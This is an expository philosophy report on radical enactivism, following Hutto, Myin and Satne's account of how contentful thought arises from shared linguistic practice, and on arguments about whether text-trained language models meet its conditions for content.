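# Radical enactivism and whether language models can have contentful thoughts

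## What radical enactivists mean by basic minds and content

Radical enactivism, a theory in the philosophy of mind, holds that the simplest minds do not represent the world, and that thoughts which can be true or false arise only when such minds grow up among people who share a language. The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin developed it mainly in two books, *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) and *Evolving Enactivism* (2017), which were about animals and humans. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are hard to fit into the theory because they learn almost entirely from what people have written and produce fluent statements without an animal's bodily experience. Both books came out before these programs were in wide use, so applying the theory to them means extending it.

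Radical enactivism is a form of enactivism, which takes its name from work that Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch published in 1991. Enactivists think of cognition as something a living creature does in its surroundings, and they reject the idea that the mind builds inner descriptions of those surroundings and then consults them. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism* explains, radical enactivists mostly modify this family of views by removing claims. They drop the claim, common among other enactivists, that even a bacterium creates meaning. They still hold that basic cognition consists in patterns of interaction between a whole organism and its environment, and that the organism's history of earlier interactions explains its current tendencies.

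### Content

Suppose a small child points across the street and says "that is a dog". Her sentence represents the animal as a dog, so if it is a fox, the sentence is false. Content, in this sense, is how a state or sentence represents the world as being, which can be true or false, accurate or inaccurate. Hutto, Kirchhoff and Myin (2014), in *Extensive enactivism*, use a phrase from the philosopher Tim Crane and say that a state with content has a "correctness condition", a condition under which it represents correctly.

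Radical enactivists chose this definition of content because it is conventional. They object that proponents of other theories promise to explain content in this ordinary sense but explain only something weaker.

Radical enactivists usually contrast content with correlation, which is a weaker relation. A tree adds roughly one ring a year, so a forester can work out its age by counting the rings. If a bad drought leaves a year without a ring, the forester will get the age wrong, but the rings will not be false, because they are not a claim about the tree's age. Philosophers call this kind of dependable correlation covariance, or information-as-covariance. *An Enactive-Ecological Approach to Information and Uncertainty* (de Carvalho and Rolla, 2020) gives the example of smoke, which indicates fire but is not a statement that there is a fire. Covariance also runs in both directions, since the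 tree's age varies with the rings just as the rings vary with the age, whereas the sentence "this tree is eighty years old" is about the tree without the tree being about the sentence.

Myin and van den Herik (2020), in *A twofold tale of one mind*, distinguish being "specific" to something from "specifying" it. When it rains in Hatfield, the soil there soaks up water, and that effect is specific to the rain. Someone who judges that it is raining in Hatfield specifies that it is, and can be wrong. For radical enactivists, only the judgement has content.

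Evan Thompson, one of the founders of enactivism, objects in his 2018 review of *Evolving Enactivism* that phenomenologists have long used "content" more broadly, for the way a thing appears to a creature, whether or not anything true or false is involved. The disagreement is partly about vocabulary. The rest of this report uses the narrower sense, so the question about language models is whether anything they do or undergo can be true or false in the way the child's remark can.

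### Basic minds and what they aim at

When a fly crosses a frog's field of view, the frog shoots out its tongue and swallows it. Cognitive scientists commonly explain this by saying that the frog's visual system forms a representation of the fly, which guides the tongue. Hutto and Myin deny that the frog needs a representation. On their view, its body and past have fitted it to respond to the fly in an organised way, without taking anything to be the case. A basic mind is one that deals with things around it without representing them as being a certain way.

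Human cognition can also be basic. Thompson describes basic cognition as every cognitive activity except those involving public language and cultural symbols, and he quotes Hutto and Myin's remark that "plenty of human cognition is basic". Even memory can be basic. Myin and van den Herik describe an animal that approaches a tree and relives an earlier moment when a dog burst out from behind it. Reliving the scene may be enough to make the animal wary, but the episode involves no date and no claim that the event took place. A person who can tell stories about her past can also recall that it was the neighbour's dog, last Friday, and then she can be mistaken about the day.

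Philosophers call the mind's directedness at things "intentionality", and many assume that it requires representation. Hutto and Myin propose a more primitive variety, Ur-intentionality (the German prefix means "original"), in which a creature is directed at things without representing them. On this view, the frog's behaviour can be directed at the fly even if the frog represents nothing.

The fly is the target because of a history of selection. Some ancestral frogs had nervous systems that happened to trigger a tongue strike when small dark things moved nearby. Where frogs lived, these things were very often flies, so those frogs ate more and left more offspring. Present-day frogs have the mechanism because it got their ancestors to flies, and in that sense the strike is for catching flies. Learning within a single lifetime can play a similar part. Hutto (2015), in *REC*, traces a creature's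 present tendencies to both the evolution of its kind and its own development.

Hutto and Myin took this appeal to selection from teleosemantics, a group of theories associated with the philosopher Ruth Millikan that use evolutionary history to explain how inner states come to have content. They keep the evolutionary history but drop the claim that it gives these states content. One reason is an old difficulty about what content the frog's state would have. It might be "fly", "small moving black dot", or "food". In the frog's habitat all of these pick out the same objects, so a mechanism that caught one caught the others, and natural selection could not favor one content over another. Jerry Fodor, who pressed the difficulty, wrote that "Darwin cares how many flies you eat" and not how you describe them.

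Some defenders of teleosemantics answer that the descriptions are complementary and that the frog's state means all of them at once. Hutto and Myin reply that even a principled way of assigning a description would explain nothing further, because the mechanism, the fly and the history already account for the frog's success. If the frog doesn't describe its prey, the question of which description it uses doesn't arise. It does arise for the child, who can be right that the animal across the street has four legs but wrong that it is a dog, and the difference affects what she says next.

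The frog can also fail, for example by snapping at a bit of grit and going hungry. It has failed by the biological standard of getting fed, but Hutto insists that failing to engage with the world effectively is not the same as failing to say how things stand. An onlooker may still want to report that the frog "thought" the grit was a fly. Myin and van den Herik consider the parallel case of a vervet monkey that gives its snake alarm when it sees a garden hose. They allow that we can describe the call as an incorrect report of a snake, but hold that the content we attribute plays no role for the monkey, whose only measure of success is not being eaten.

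Hutto and Myin hold that a living creature such as a frog can adapt flexibly to its circumstances without representing them, and that things can look or feel a certain way to it. So on their view, the frog is more than a simple reflex machine.

The neuroscientist Eric Thomson raised a harder case in a comment on one of Hutto and Myin's posts presenting their 2017 book. A young songbird listens to an adult's song and may then go months without singing. When it starts, it sings badly, hears itself, and gradually matches its song to the adult's. Birds deafened before this stage never achieve the match. Thomson argued that the bird must have stored a template of the song and be comparing its own efforts with it, which is hard to describe without content. Myin replied that the early listening leaves structural changes in the bird, that these correspond to the adult's song and guide the later learning,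 and that nothing is gained by adding that they represent the song.

Thomson's evidence shows that the bird retains something specific to one song, but not whether what it retains is true or false of anything, as the strict definition requires. If Myin's answer is right, though, memory of a particular song and months of correction by error can occur without content, so his theory needs to explain what content adds.

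### The hard problem of content

The argument so far is that we can explain the frog and the songbird without content, so we don't need to posit it. Hutto and Myin also argue that the usual scientific resources could not account for content, a difficulty they call the hard problem of content.

A state with content can be judged by a standard of truth or accuracy. A naturalistic theory of content has to explain where that standard comes from, using only scientifically respectable concepts. Hutto and Myin consider the concepts that existing theories use.

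- **Correlation.** Tree rings vary with age, but when the correlation breaks down nothing has been said falsely. There is just a tree with a ring missing.
- **Structural likeness.** A pattern of activity in a brain may share the structure of something outside it, as a map shares the structure of a city. But the veins of a leaf may have the same layout as a river delta, and neither is an inaccurate picture of the other.
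- **Biological function.** This does bring in a standard, since a heart can fail to pump and a frog can fail to feed. It is a standard of doing what helped one's ancestors survive, and that can part company with truth. A rabbit that bolts at every rustle does well, although there is hardly ever a fox.

On this view, combining information as covariance with function does not explain content, because function adds only a norm of useful action to something that had no norms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the choice between notions of information as a dilemma. Mere covariance is scientifically respectable but yields no content, while a richer notion, on which information already represents the world as being a certain way, yields content only by assuming what needed explaining.

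This challenge shows only that the listed materials do not amount to content as they stand. A better theory might yet connect them, and several philosophers believe that one already has. Miłkowski (2015), for example, argues in *The Hard Problem of Content* that the problem was solved long ago and that Hutto and Myin judge minds by a stricter standard than they apply to language.

### Why Hutto and Myin keep content

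Hutto and Myin accept that some speech and thought has content, so they reject eliminativism, the view that nothing really does. When a child says "that is a dog", she says something true or false, and an adult who silently judges the same thing makes a true or false judgment. They claim that content comes late, both in evolution and in each person's life, and that it comes from outside the individual. It needs a linguistic practice, a shared way of using words in which the participants treat uses as correct or incorrect.

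Hutto and Myin themselves point out a threat of circularity. Joining a practice takes cognition. If cognition always involves being directed at things, and being directed at things always involves content, then a child would need content before she could join the practice that is supposed to give it to her. They avoid the circle by denying that being directed at things always involves content, and the main role of Ur-intentionality in their theory is to make this denial possible. Hutto and Satne (2015), in *The natural origins of content*, likewise say that philosophers can make progress only if they stop assuming that all intentionality has content. A child with only a basic mind can already follow a pointing finger, copy a sound and respond to a frown. She says "dog" at a fox, her father says "no, that's a fox", and over many such exchanges she comes to use the word under a standard that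 does not depend on what she wants or what happens to work. Other people and their practices provide scaffolding, which is support that enables a mind to do what it could not do alone.

Critics have objected that the hard problem, if it is sound, should defeat this social account too. Hutto and Myin reply that the problem is insoluble only for those who limit themselves to correlation, likeness and function, whereas they themselves also draw on other sciences, including anthropology and developmental psychology. This answers the charge of inconsistency but does not yet show how social practices give rise to content. Thompson judged that the 2017 book offers "a proposal for an account" more than an account.

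For radical enactivists, content belongs to an activity in its setting, so gaining content does not mean acquiring a new inner part. Myin and van den Herik compare a designer who doodles absent-mindedly with the same designer sketching to show someone what an Eames lounge chair looks like. The doodle is neither right nor wrong, but if the sketch shows a Rietveld chair, she has made a mistake. The sketch's content is not stored in the lines or in her head. The history of an activity also matters. A toddler who copies a chess player's hand movements has not checkmated anyone, because he did not come to those movements by learning the game. By the same reasoning, finding a structure inside a computer that corresponds to dogs, or failing to find one, would not settle whether the computer has thoughts about dogs.

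### Language models and the puzzle they pose

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates which piece of text is likely to come next. Its core is a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous body of writing, including books, web pages and computer code. At each point the network assigns probabilities to the possible next words or parts of words, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the continuation people wrote more probable. In the next stage, post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings of its replies, and on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as a sum or a program that has to run. To answer a question, the model produces a reply one piece at a time.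 Developers can also set it to work as an agent, where other software carries out the actions it writes down, such as a web search or a change to a file, and returns the results as further input. Many current models also take in images and sound.

A language model that accepts images can reply to a photograph with "that is a dog", and a user can correct it. Its pretraining text contains many exchanges in which one person calls an animal a dog and another objects that it is a wolf, as well as the dictionaries and field guides people use to settle such disputes. In post-training, raters mark down answers that make such mistakes. All of this comes from the practices that, on Hutto and Myin's account, first made it possible to say anything true or false.

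A language model seems to have nothing like the frog's basic mind. None of its ancestors had to catch anything to survive, and it had no contact with dogs before it was trained on the word. Errors shape the model, as they shape the songbird, but if Myin is right about the songbird, correction by error does not amount to content. Pretraining also corrects the model against more text. In a human life, the basic mind comes first and shared practices work on it. A language model appears to have been through those practices, or at least their written products, without the basic mind they are supposed to build on.

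## How shared practices are supposed to produce content

Radical enactivists hold that a child gets her first thoughts that can be true or false by joining a shared practice. This can explain where those thoughts come from only if she can join the practice without already having such thoughts.

### The essential tension

Some philosophers believe that joining does require them, and that every social explanation of content therefore contains an "essential tension". Hutto and Myin set it out as three premises:

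1. Taking part in a social practice requires cognition.
2. Cognition entails intentionality, the mind's directedness at things.
3. Intentionality entails content.

If all three are true, the explanation is circular. Glenda Satne, who has developed the account with Hutto, gives much the same premises in *A Two-Step Theory of the Evolution of Human Thinking*, with "intelligence" in place of "cognition". Intelligence here includes the ability to learn, which every newcomer to a practice needs.

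Hutto and Myin reject the third premise and keep the other two, because Ur-intentionality involves no content. This removes the circle in principle, but Ur-intentionality alone can't explain how children learn to talk, since frogs have it too and never do. For the account to work, the specific abilities a child uses to join a practice must also be free of content, and Hutto and Myin must explain how those abilities lead to content.

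In their 2015 paper, Hutto and Satne assembled such an account from three older traditions. Slors (2015), in *Two Improvements to the Intentional Stance Theory*, describes what each contributes. Evolutionary theories like Millikan's explain Ur-intentionality. Daniel Dennett's theory explains states with content. It holds that a creature has beliefs if ascribing beliefs to it is a good way to interpret and predict its behaviour. Pragmatist theories, which locate the meaning of words in their use, explain how creatures with only Ur-intentionality could have developed the practice of ascribing beliefs to one another.

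Slors finds a further role for Ur-intentionality, which he thinks Hutto and Satne imply without stating. Critics have long complained that Dennett's theory makes beliefs depend merely on the observer. Ur-intentionality exists whether or not anyone ascribes it, so if we ascribe beliefs to creatures that already have it, our ascriptions have an objective basis. Since people also say that a chess computer "wants" to take a bishop, Slors's point can only concern when such talk is more than a convenience.

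### Responding to the same things

Norman Malcolm described a dog that chases a cat up a tree and keeps barking after the cat has slipped away. We would naturally say the dog believes the cat is up there. Donald Davidson, who held that thought depends on language, objected that nothing in the dog's behaviour shows whether it takes the cat to be a cat, an animal or just something to chase. In *Demystifying Davidson*, Hutto and Satne (2017) agree that the dog's behaviour gives no grounds for ascribing content. They still credit the dog with a mind, because it is directed at the cat and the tree, and its feelings, wants and actions fit together. They treat our report that the dog "thinks the cat is in the tree" as a clumsy way of picking out what it is directed at.

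Hutto and Myin describe such a creature as "set up to be set off" by certain things around it. Evolution and individual learning set it up this way. Kiverstein and Rietveld (2015), in *The Primacy of Skilled Intentionality*, reconstruct the next step in Hutto and Satne's account, in which other members of the group also shape its responses. A mother who gasps whenever her toddler goes near the stove changes how he responds to stoves, and he may later do the same for his younger sister. In this way, the members of a group come to respond alike, and to far more things than they would have alone, eventually including the sounds of a language. Kiverstein and Rietveld note that this does not explain how humans came to live in such groups, and they suggest that theories of how humans evolved to teach one another could help. Responding alike does not amount to content either, since a starling that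 turns when its flock turns has not said anything.

A learner and her teacher also need to respond to the same object. Davidson called this triangulation, in which each person reacts both to the object and to the other person's reaction. Suppose a dog trots past, a child squeals, and her father says "dog". The light reaching her eyes and the activity in her nerves also help cause the squeal, but her father is not reacting to those. The dog is the nearest thing they are both reacting to, so the word can come to be about the dog. Triangulation also allows for error, since one of them may react in a way that the other does not accept.

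Davidson thought that a creature could have beliefs only if it had the concept of belief, which includes the idea that a belief can be false. He thought it could get that concept only by learning to interpret what others say. He also held that we have no vocabulary for describing what comes between mindless behaviour and thought. The philosopher John McDowell complained that this position "smacks of magic".

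Hutto and Satne keep triangulation but change what it requires. In their version, the child and her father can attend to the dog together without either of them representing it, largely because humans have evolved to group things in similar ways. They also think that requiring the child to have the concept of belief is too intellectual. She only has to adjust to the norms of talking with other people and, in doing so, become acquainted with the possibility that someone else sees the same world differently.

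The reply to the essential tension needs evidence here. *Elementary mind minding, enactivist-style* grants that some joint attention requires a sophisticated grasp of what other people think. Infants who are just beginning to share attention with adults, around their first birthday, arguably do not need it. Psychologists who believe that infants already represent other people's goals would describe the same behaviour in terms of content. The behaviour therefore fits Hutto and Satne's description but does not show that it is correct.

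### Correction by others and by oneself

Joint attention fixes what a word could be about, but the child must also be able to use the word wrongly. Hutto and Myin offered only a broad outline of how practices give rise to content and referred readers to Satne's papers for work on the details. Satne's *Interaction and self-correction* (2014) starts from the difference between misapplying a concept and not applying it at all. If John has been adding correctly and then says that 57 + 124 is 171, he has made a mistake in addition, whereas if he only shrugs, he is not adding.

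This difference is hard to explain. On one type of theory, John has a concept if he is disposed, under suitable conditions, to apply it to the right things, and he makes a mistake when the conditions are not suitable. Suppose he says that 5 + 6 is 12. He may be adding badly, or he may be doing another operation for which 12 is the right answer. His dispositions fit both descriptions. We can choose between them only by assuming that he was trying to add, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. John might also be unable to notice that the conditions were unsuitable, so the theory does not explain how he could correct himself. It could add a disposition to check his answers, but if he had to learn that too, and could get it wrong, he would need another disposition to check the checking.

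Satne also rejects the explanation she finds in Davidson, that a mistake is a disagreement between a speaker and an interpreter. The interpreter must already have the idea of a mistake, and Davidson does not explain how anyone acquires it.

Satne's own proposal divides self-correction into three parts: applying a concept, assessing that use, and changing what one does as a result. At first the child makes the assessment through other people. She has what Satne calls sensitivity to correction, a disposition to change how she applies a concept when people she is face to face with approve or disapprove. This does not require her to think about their beliefs. Satne holds that infants can respond to the emotions in people's faces from birth, and that somewhat later they look to an adult when unsure what to make of an object. As the child learns, she depends less on having someone there to correct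 her. She can imagine how her answer would look from another point of view and change it herself.

Some of Satne's evidence comes from the psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely. They argue that a child who is addressed by an adult and shown something applies the lesson to all similar cases, whereas a child who merely watches ties it to the situation in which she saw it. In other studies, children of about two told puppets and adults how a thing "is done" and complained when the puppets or adults did it differently. These studies support Satne's view more directly, because the children seem to think that the standard applies to everyone. A child who only wanted to please adults would have little reason to correct a puppet.

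But the earlier puzzle about John remains, because any finite series of approving and disapproving looks fits both addition and some other operation that has given the same answers so far. Satne accepts that a young child's concepts have little content and blurred boundaries. Her proposal explains how a child comes to follow some standard better than it explains which standard the child follows.

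### Claims that answer to how things are

Children correct one another about games as well as words, but a wrong move in a game is not false, so content requires more than a practice with rules. Hutto and Myin say that it requires a special sort of norm. They describe this norm in the words of the philosopher Huw Price, who wrote that language users "bind themselves, in principle, to standards beyond themselves".

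For radical enactivists, content arises in practices where people can ask whether a statement is true, explain what they meant by a word, and defend or withdraw what they said. If everyone in a village says that the bird calling in the wood at night is an owl, when it is a nightjar, the statement is false even though nobody disapproves of it and it does no harm. The villagers are bound by a standard beyond their own agreement if they would accept that someone who went into the wood with a lamp could prove them all wrong. Some uses of language fall outside this, such as "hello", which is not true or false, though there are right and wrong times to say it.

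Public symbols, above all words, make such questions possible. Other people can repeat the villagers' sentence, dispute it and check it the next day. The philosopher Danièle Moyal-Sharrock, in *From Deed to Word* (2019), cites several passages of Hutto and Myin's 2017 book in which they limit contentful thought and speech to minds that have mastered a specialised practice with public norms for using symbols.

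Hutto and Satne are more cautious about what Davidson's arguments can prove. They conclude that learning a language is enough to give someone a view of the world that can be right or wrong, and that this is how humans acquire one, but the arguments do not show that it is the only way. The claim that content depends on language would then describe how things in fact are, leaving open whether some other kind of creature could get content differently.

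The account is least developed on how a child gets from caring about approval to caring about truth. Satne describes correction becoming gradually independent of the people who happen to be present. Hutto and Satne write of a "cognitive friction" between speakers that teaches them there can be contrasting views of a single world. Both descriptions cover what a competent speaker can do, but they don't explain in detail how she became able to do it. Triangulation may explain part of this. When the child and her father disagree about an animal, it is usually still there, so they can go closer and look again. If the child sees that her father's correction was mistaken, she has some reason to separate what is true from what he approves of.

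### Kinks without gaps

Each step in this account is small, yet Hutto and Myin think minds with content differ in kind from minds without it. They say the story of how content arose has "kinks", or sharp turns, but no gaps. For example, children who kick a ball around a field every day might gradually settle on boundaries and a way of keeping score. No one learns a radically new way of kicking at any point, but by the end a ball can be out of play and a team can lose, which wasn't possible on the first day.

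Hutto and Myin believe that content could have arisen in much the same way. Evolution produced animals that could learn from one another, social learning made more complicated practices possible, and some of those practices allowed people to make claims. Hutto and Satne (2017), in *Continuity skepticism in doubt*, sketch how such an explanation could avoid any break in evolution. On this view, biological history can be continuous even though later minds can do quite different things from earlier ones. Cognition also keeps its basic character throughout, since making a claim is still something a person does in her surroundings.

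Hutto and Satne describe contentless directedness as a platform on which people could build the practices that brought content into the world. They deny that it is a halfway stage between mindless behaviour and thought. In her 2014 paper, however, Satne called sensitivity to correction a "middle step" between merely causal responses and attitudes with content. The two descriptions are compatible if creatures that have only contentless directedness can show this sensitivity together. They are harder to reconcile if the "minimal" concepts that Satne attributes to young children already have a little content, because there would then be a halfway stage.

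Hutto and Satne also discuss the philosopher Olivia Sultanescu's objection that however many steps we insert between minds without content and minds with it, we can still ask how the last step without content led to the first step with it. They compare this to Zeno's paradox, in which a runner never finishes because there is always some distance left to divide. They agree with Sultanescu that it would be hopeless to try to describe what thought was like from the inside at every stage. But they think an explanation doesn't need this if it shows how scientists' claims about basic minds connect with what we ordinarily say about beliefs.

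Hutto and Myin are willing to accept such an explanation because of what they call relaxed naturalism. A strict naturalist wants to restate facts about content entirely in the terms of the natural sciences. A relaxed naturalist holds that philosophy and science constrain each other, but that neither has to reduce to the other. Philosophers work out the main steps an explanation must include, and researchers in fields such as anthropology, comparative psychology and social neuroscience fill in the details. Hutto and Myin also appeal to these wider resources in reply to critics who charge that the pair's own hard problem defeats the account.

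Many of the details are still missing, especially for the earliest speakers. A child today joins an existing practice whose members can correct her, but the first humans to make claims had nobody to learn from. *Towards Explanation of the Natural Origins of Content* describes Hutto and Satne's work as a framework, and proposes to fill it in with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's theory that human thinking evolved as our ancestors came to share goals and attention. The missing details matter less for deciding whether a newcomer to an existing practice, such as a child or a language model, has acquired content from it.

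### Can the account explain norms?

A more fundamental objection is that no scientific explanation, even a non-reductive one, can account for the norms that content involves. Scientists describe people in the third person. But someone who says "you told me it was a dog, and it isn't" is speaking in the second person and holding the listener to what he said. A psychologist could record that the father frowned and that the child changed her word, but the record would not include the fact that the child had been wrong. On this objection, Hutto and Satne should become liberal naturalists, who accept such norms as real without requiring science to account for them.

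Relaxed naturalists have so far declined to do so. Hutto and Satne can reply that they never set out to extract norms from scientific findings. They follow the philosopher Robert Sinclair in asking philosophy to describe norms in a way that shows how natural capacities could produce them. Scientists can then study those capacities. Satne's work also partly answers the complaint about the third person, since she explains correction through encounters between people who respond to each other.

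This reply is reasonable, but it limits what the account can achieve. Hutto and Satne may be able to explain how creatures came to live by norms of truth, but their explanation will rely on the idea of a norm. It will therefore not explain how error became possible in a world that began without it.

### The conditions for content

The account yields the following conditions. It concerns animals and human beings, so applying any of these conditions to other systems is an inference.

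- The creature is directed at things around it without yet representing them. Hutto, Myin and Satne all state that human thought builds on this. It is an inference that anything with content must have started in the same way.
- Other members of its group shape how it responds to things, and it can attend to an object together with them. Hutto and Satne state this about how humans come to take part in practices.
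- It changes what it does when others correct it, and later learns to correct itself. Satne states this as a condition for having concepts. That Hutto and Myin would require it is an inference from their reference to her work.
- It has mastered a practice with public norms for using symbols. Hutto and Myin state this as a requirement, while Hutto and Satne say only that mastering a language is sufficient.
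- It treats its claims as answering to a standard beyond itself. Hutto and Myin state this, using Price's phrase. It is an inference that agreement within a whole community would not be enough to meet the standard.
- It takes part in the practice with other people, and does not merely learn from a record of what they said. This is an inference. Satne does define sensitivity to correction in terms of face-to-face encounters, but she was explaining how children learn.

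## The case that text-trained models qualify

If content comes from shared practices, language models are promising candidates for having it, because they learn from little else. Someone who accepts Hutto and Myin's account of content could argue as follows:

1. Content comes from shared practices, above all linguistic ones. No inner ingredient such as correlation, structural likeness or biological function produces it.
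2. The record of those practices shapes a language model more thoroughly than it shapes any person.
3. A system that this record has shaped well enough to use words as competent speakers do needs nothing further in order to have content.

The conclusion is that capable language models have content.

Hutto and Myin accept the first premise, and their remarks on computers suggest that they would apply it to machines. *The Cognitive Basis of Computation*, by Hutto, Myin and colleagues, discusses a circuit that outputs five volts only when both inputs receive five volts. If five volts stands for "true", the circuit computes "and", because its output is true only when both inputs are. If five volts stands for "false", the same circuit computes "or". The voltages don't determine which function it computes. Hutto and colleagues hold that what a device computes depends on the practices of the people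 who use it. So a radical enactivist would not count it against a language model that it has only numbers inside it.

The second premise is a factual claim about training, which radical enactivism doesn't imply or rule out. The third is an addition to radical enactivism. The nearest thing to it in the radical enactivist literature is Hutto and Satne's conclusion that learning a language is enough to give someone a view of the world that can be right or wrong. But they were writing about human learners, who already respond to dogs and share attention with their parents. Learning a language may not be enough for a system that starts with neither ability.

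### More language than anyone has heard

In *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) give the best support for the claim about training. They note that language models encounter orders of magnitude more language than any person does. They also think language is unusually rich to learn from, because each vocabulary contains thousands of distinctions that earlier generations worked out. For example, hardly anyone could invent number words, but children learn them easily, and people without them struggle to keep track of exact quantities even when everyone around them counts.

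Lupyan and colleagues argue that human intelligence depends heavily on this inheritance. Deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language have difficulty with spatial reasoning and with working out what other people think. Adults who lose language after a stroke can find it hard to see that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. If language does this much for people, it is less surprising that a powerful learning system trained on text picks up causal connections and similarities between things it has never perceived. During training, models also develop some abilities that researchers had thought a learner needs before acquiring language, such as working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words.

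A direct test would compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data. Lupyan and colleagues predict that the second group would do well at what animals do but poorly at analogies and at reasoning about other people's beliefs.

A radical enactivist could accept all of this and still ask what would give a language model's states content. Lupyan and colleagues attribute language models' abilities to a compressed model of the world that the network acquires. In Hutto and Myin's terms that is structural likeness, which they think yields no content by itself. Anyone arguing that language models qualify must therefore show that the norms of the practice also apply to the model, because what training builds inside the network is not enough.

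### Meaning without grounding

Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, argues that language models do not have the symbol grounding problem, which takes its name from a 1990 paper by Stevan Harnad. The problem is the basis of a common objection that a model trained on text has never met a dog, so its word "dog" cannot be about dogs.

Gubelmann starts from a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two people are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages, and eventually cuts the line and impersonates one of them. Then a bear attacks the other person, who asks for advice on fighting it off with sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail to help because it has never connected the word "stick" with sticks.

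Gubelmann adds two more islanders, who are experts at fighting off bears and talk about nothing else. If the octopus had listened to them too, it could give good advice without ever having touched a stick. Most people know what sticks and bears are but would still be of little use. The octopus needed to hear more conversation about fighting off bears.

The worry that even excellent advice would mean nothing to the octopus rests, according to Gubelmann, on two assumptions. One is that thinking is manipulating symbols in an inner "language of thought", which nobody uses in public and which must therefore get its meaning in some other way. The other is that words have meaning by being matched up with objects. Pragmatists reject the second assumption and hold that "this is a dog" means something because a community has norms for when to say it, while "tkr br drkg" means nothing because it has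 no such norms. These norms leave patterns in what people write, and Gubelmann argues that a model can infer the norms from the patterns.

Radical enactivists can agree with much of this, since they also reject inner symbols and look to public practice for standards of correctness. They have more reason to doubt Gubelmann's empirical argument. Gubelmann points out that if meaning required contact with objects, there should be language tasks that text-trained models can't do, yet models have mastered one supposedly impossible task after another. This counts against Bender and Koller's prediction. But Hutto and Myin don't treat good performance as a sign of content, whether in a model or in the frog. Gubelmann also leaves open whether language models understand what they produce.

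Gubelmann denied that the models themselves have inner symbols, partly because they were poor at systematic reasoning, such as drawing valid deductions, so researchers had no need to posit such symbols. This reason is weaker now, because models have become much better at such reasoning since 2024. The improvement matters little to radical enactivists, who see no need for a language of thought even in people.

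A greater difficulty is that patterns in text show what people have said, which may violate the norms for what they ought to say. If most writers misuse a word, a model that predicts them well will misuse it too.

### Feedback as correction

Arai and Tsugawa (2024) address this difficulty in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* using the philosopher Robert Brandom's inferentialism. On this view, the meaning of a sentence lies in what it follows from and what follows from it, under the norms of a community. Brandom insists that these norms are more than regularities in behaviour, because what people regularly do may be wrong.

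Brandom thinks that the inference from "this is an apple" to "this is a fruit" is good as it stands, though a logician might want to add the premise that all apples are fruits. In his view, anyone who knows what "apple" means is already prepared to make the inference. Arai and Tsugawa argue that language models acquire inferences like this one from many examples of people making them, without anyone programming in a logical rule.

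For the norms, Arai and Tsugawa look to post-training. In a common method, a person compares two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives every reply a score r. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average:

−ln σ(r(preferred reply) − r(rejected reply))

The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a number between 0 and 1. If the two replies score the same, the quantity is about 0.69, and if the preferred reply is two points ahead, it falls to about 0.13. The developers then adjust the language model so that its replies score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behavior. Arai and Tsugawa regard low scores as sanctions, like the disapproval a speaker meets when she breaks a norm. On their view, this exchange with people settles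 what counts as correct for a model.

Preference training partly resembles Satne's account of a child who changes how she uses a word when adults frown. But the training formula includes only preferences, so if raters prefer a false reply, the model learns to give it. Arai and Tsugawa accept this, and point out that if someone replaced "apples are red" with "apples are rainbow-colored" throughout the training text, the model would probably come to treat apples as rainbow-colored. They conclude that a consensus theory of truth, on which truth depends on the norms and attitudes of a community of speakers, is the right one for language models.

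Hutto and Myin could not agree with them, because on their view the villagers who all take a nightjar for an owl are wrong, and a practice in which consensus decides what is true does not allow for that mistake. Post-training on tasks that a computer can check comes closer to what Hutto and Myin want, because the answer to a sum can be wrong even if every rater likes it.

Arai and Tsugawa also describe places where Brandom's theory fits language models poorly. The theory gives perception a role in inference, so a text-only model fits a more extreme theory than his, though a model that also takes in images might fit his. Brandom distinguishes creatures that reason with concepts from those that merely sense and respond, and Arai and Tsugawa leave open which group language models belong to.

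### Claims about the world

Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* offers a pragmatist account in which claims are answerable to the world. It builds on a distinction drawn by Huw Price, from whom Hutto and Myin took their phrase about "standards beyond themselves".

Price separates two things that philosophers call representation. A fuel gauge represents the level of petrol because its needle moves as the level changes. Price calls this e-representation, for "environmental" or "externalist". The sentence "the cat is on the mat" has a role in reasoning, since it rules out "the cat is outside" and, if the mat is in the living room, implies that the cat is in the living room. Price calls this i-representation, for "inferential" or "internalist".

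Commenting on one of Hutto and Myin's posts about their 2017 book, Carl Sachs observed that Hutto and Myin cannot accept this distinction between tracking and inferential representation as it stands. They deny that tracking the environment is a way of representing it, so for them every representation would have to be inferential. This helps the case for language models, because Leighton thinks the models clearly meet the standard for inferential representation. They draw the expected consequences from a sentence, avoid the ones it rules out, and adjust when a user objects.

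Leighton then asks when a sentence is also about the world. A thermometer follows the temperature whether or not anyone is looking, but a map of Pittsburgh doesn't change when the city builds a new street, and somebody has to redraw it. Maps and statements keep up with the world only because people maintain them. Leighton proposes that such a symbol is about the world if people are entitled to treat it that way, which requires three things of the practice in which they use it:

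- **Public answerability.** Other people can challenge the claim and ask for reasons.
- **Error-sensitivity.** If things turn out to be otherwise, people have to withdraw or revise it.
- **World-involving defeaters.** Observations, instrument readings and failed actions count as grounds for withdrawing it.

Suppose someone says that the train arrives at three. If it hasn't come by a quarter past, she can't just repeat her claim, and anyone who relied on it should make other plans. The villagers' practice also meets Leighton's conditions, provided the villagers would let someone with a lamp prove them wrong. These conditions are therefore close to what Hutto and Myin ask for. One difference is that Leighton treats misrepresentation as losing one's entitlement to a claim, which doesn't easily account for a mistake that nobody discovers.

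Leighton says that whether a language model's statements are about the world depends on what one thinks entitlement requires. A minimal pragmatist requires only that people use the statements within a practice of this kind. Other philosophers would also require the speaker to have certain intentions, the words to have causal links to things, or the system to have a suitable biological function.

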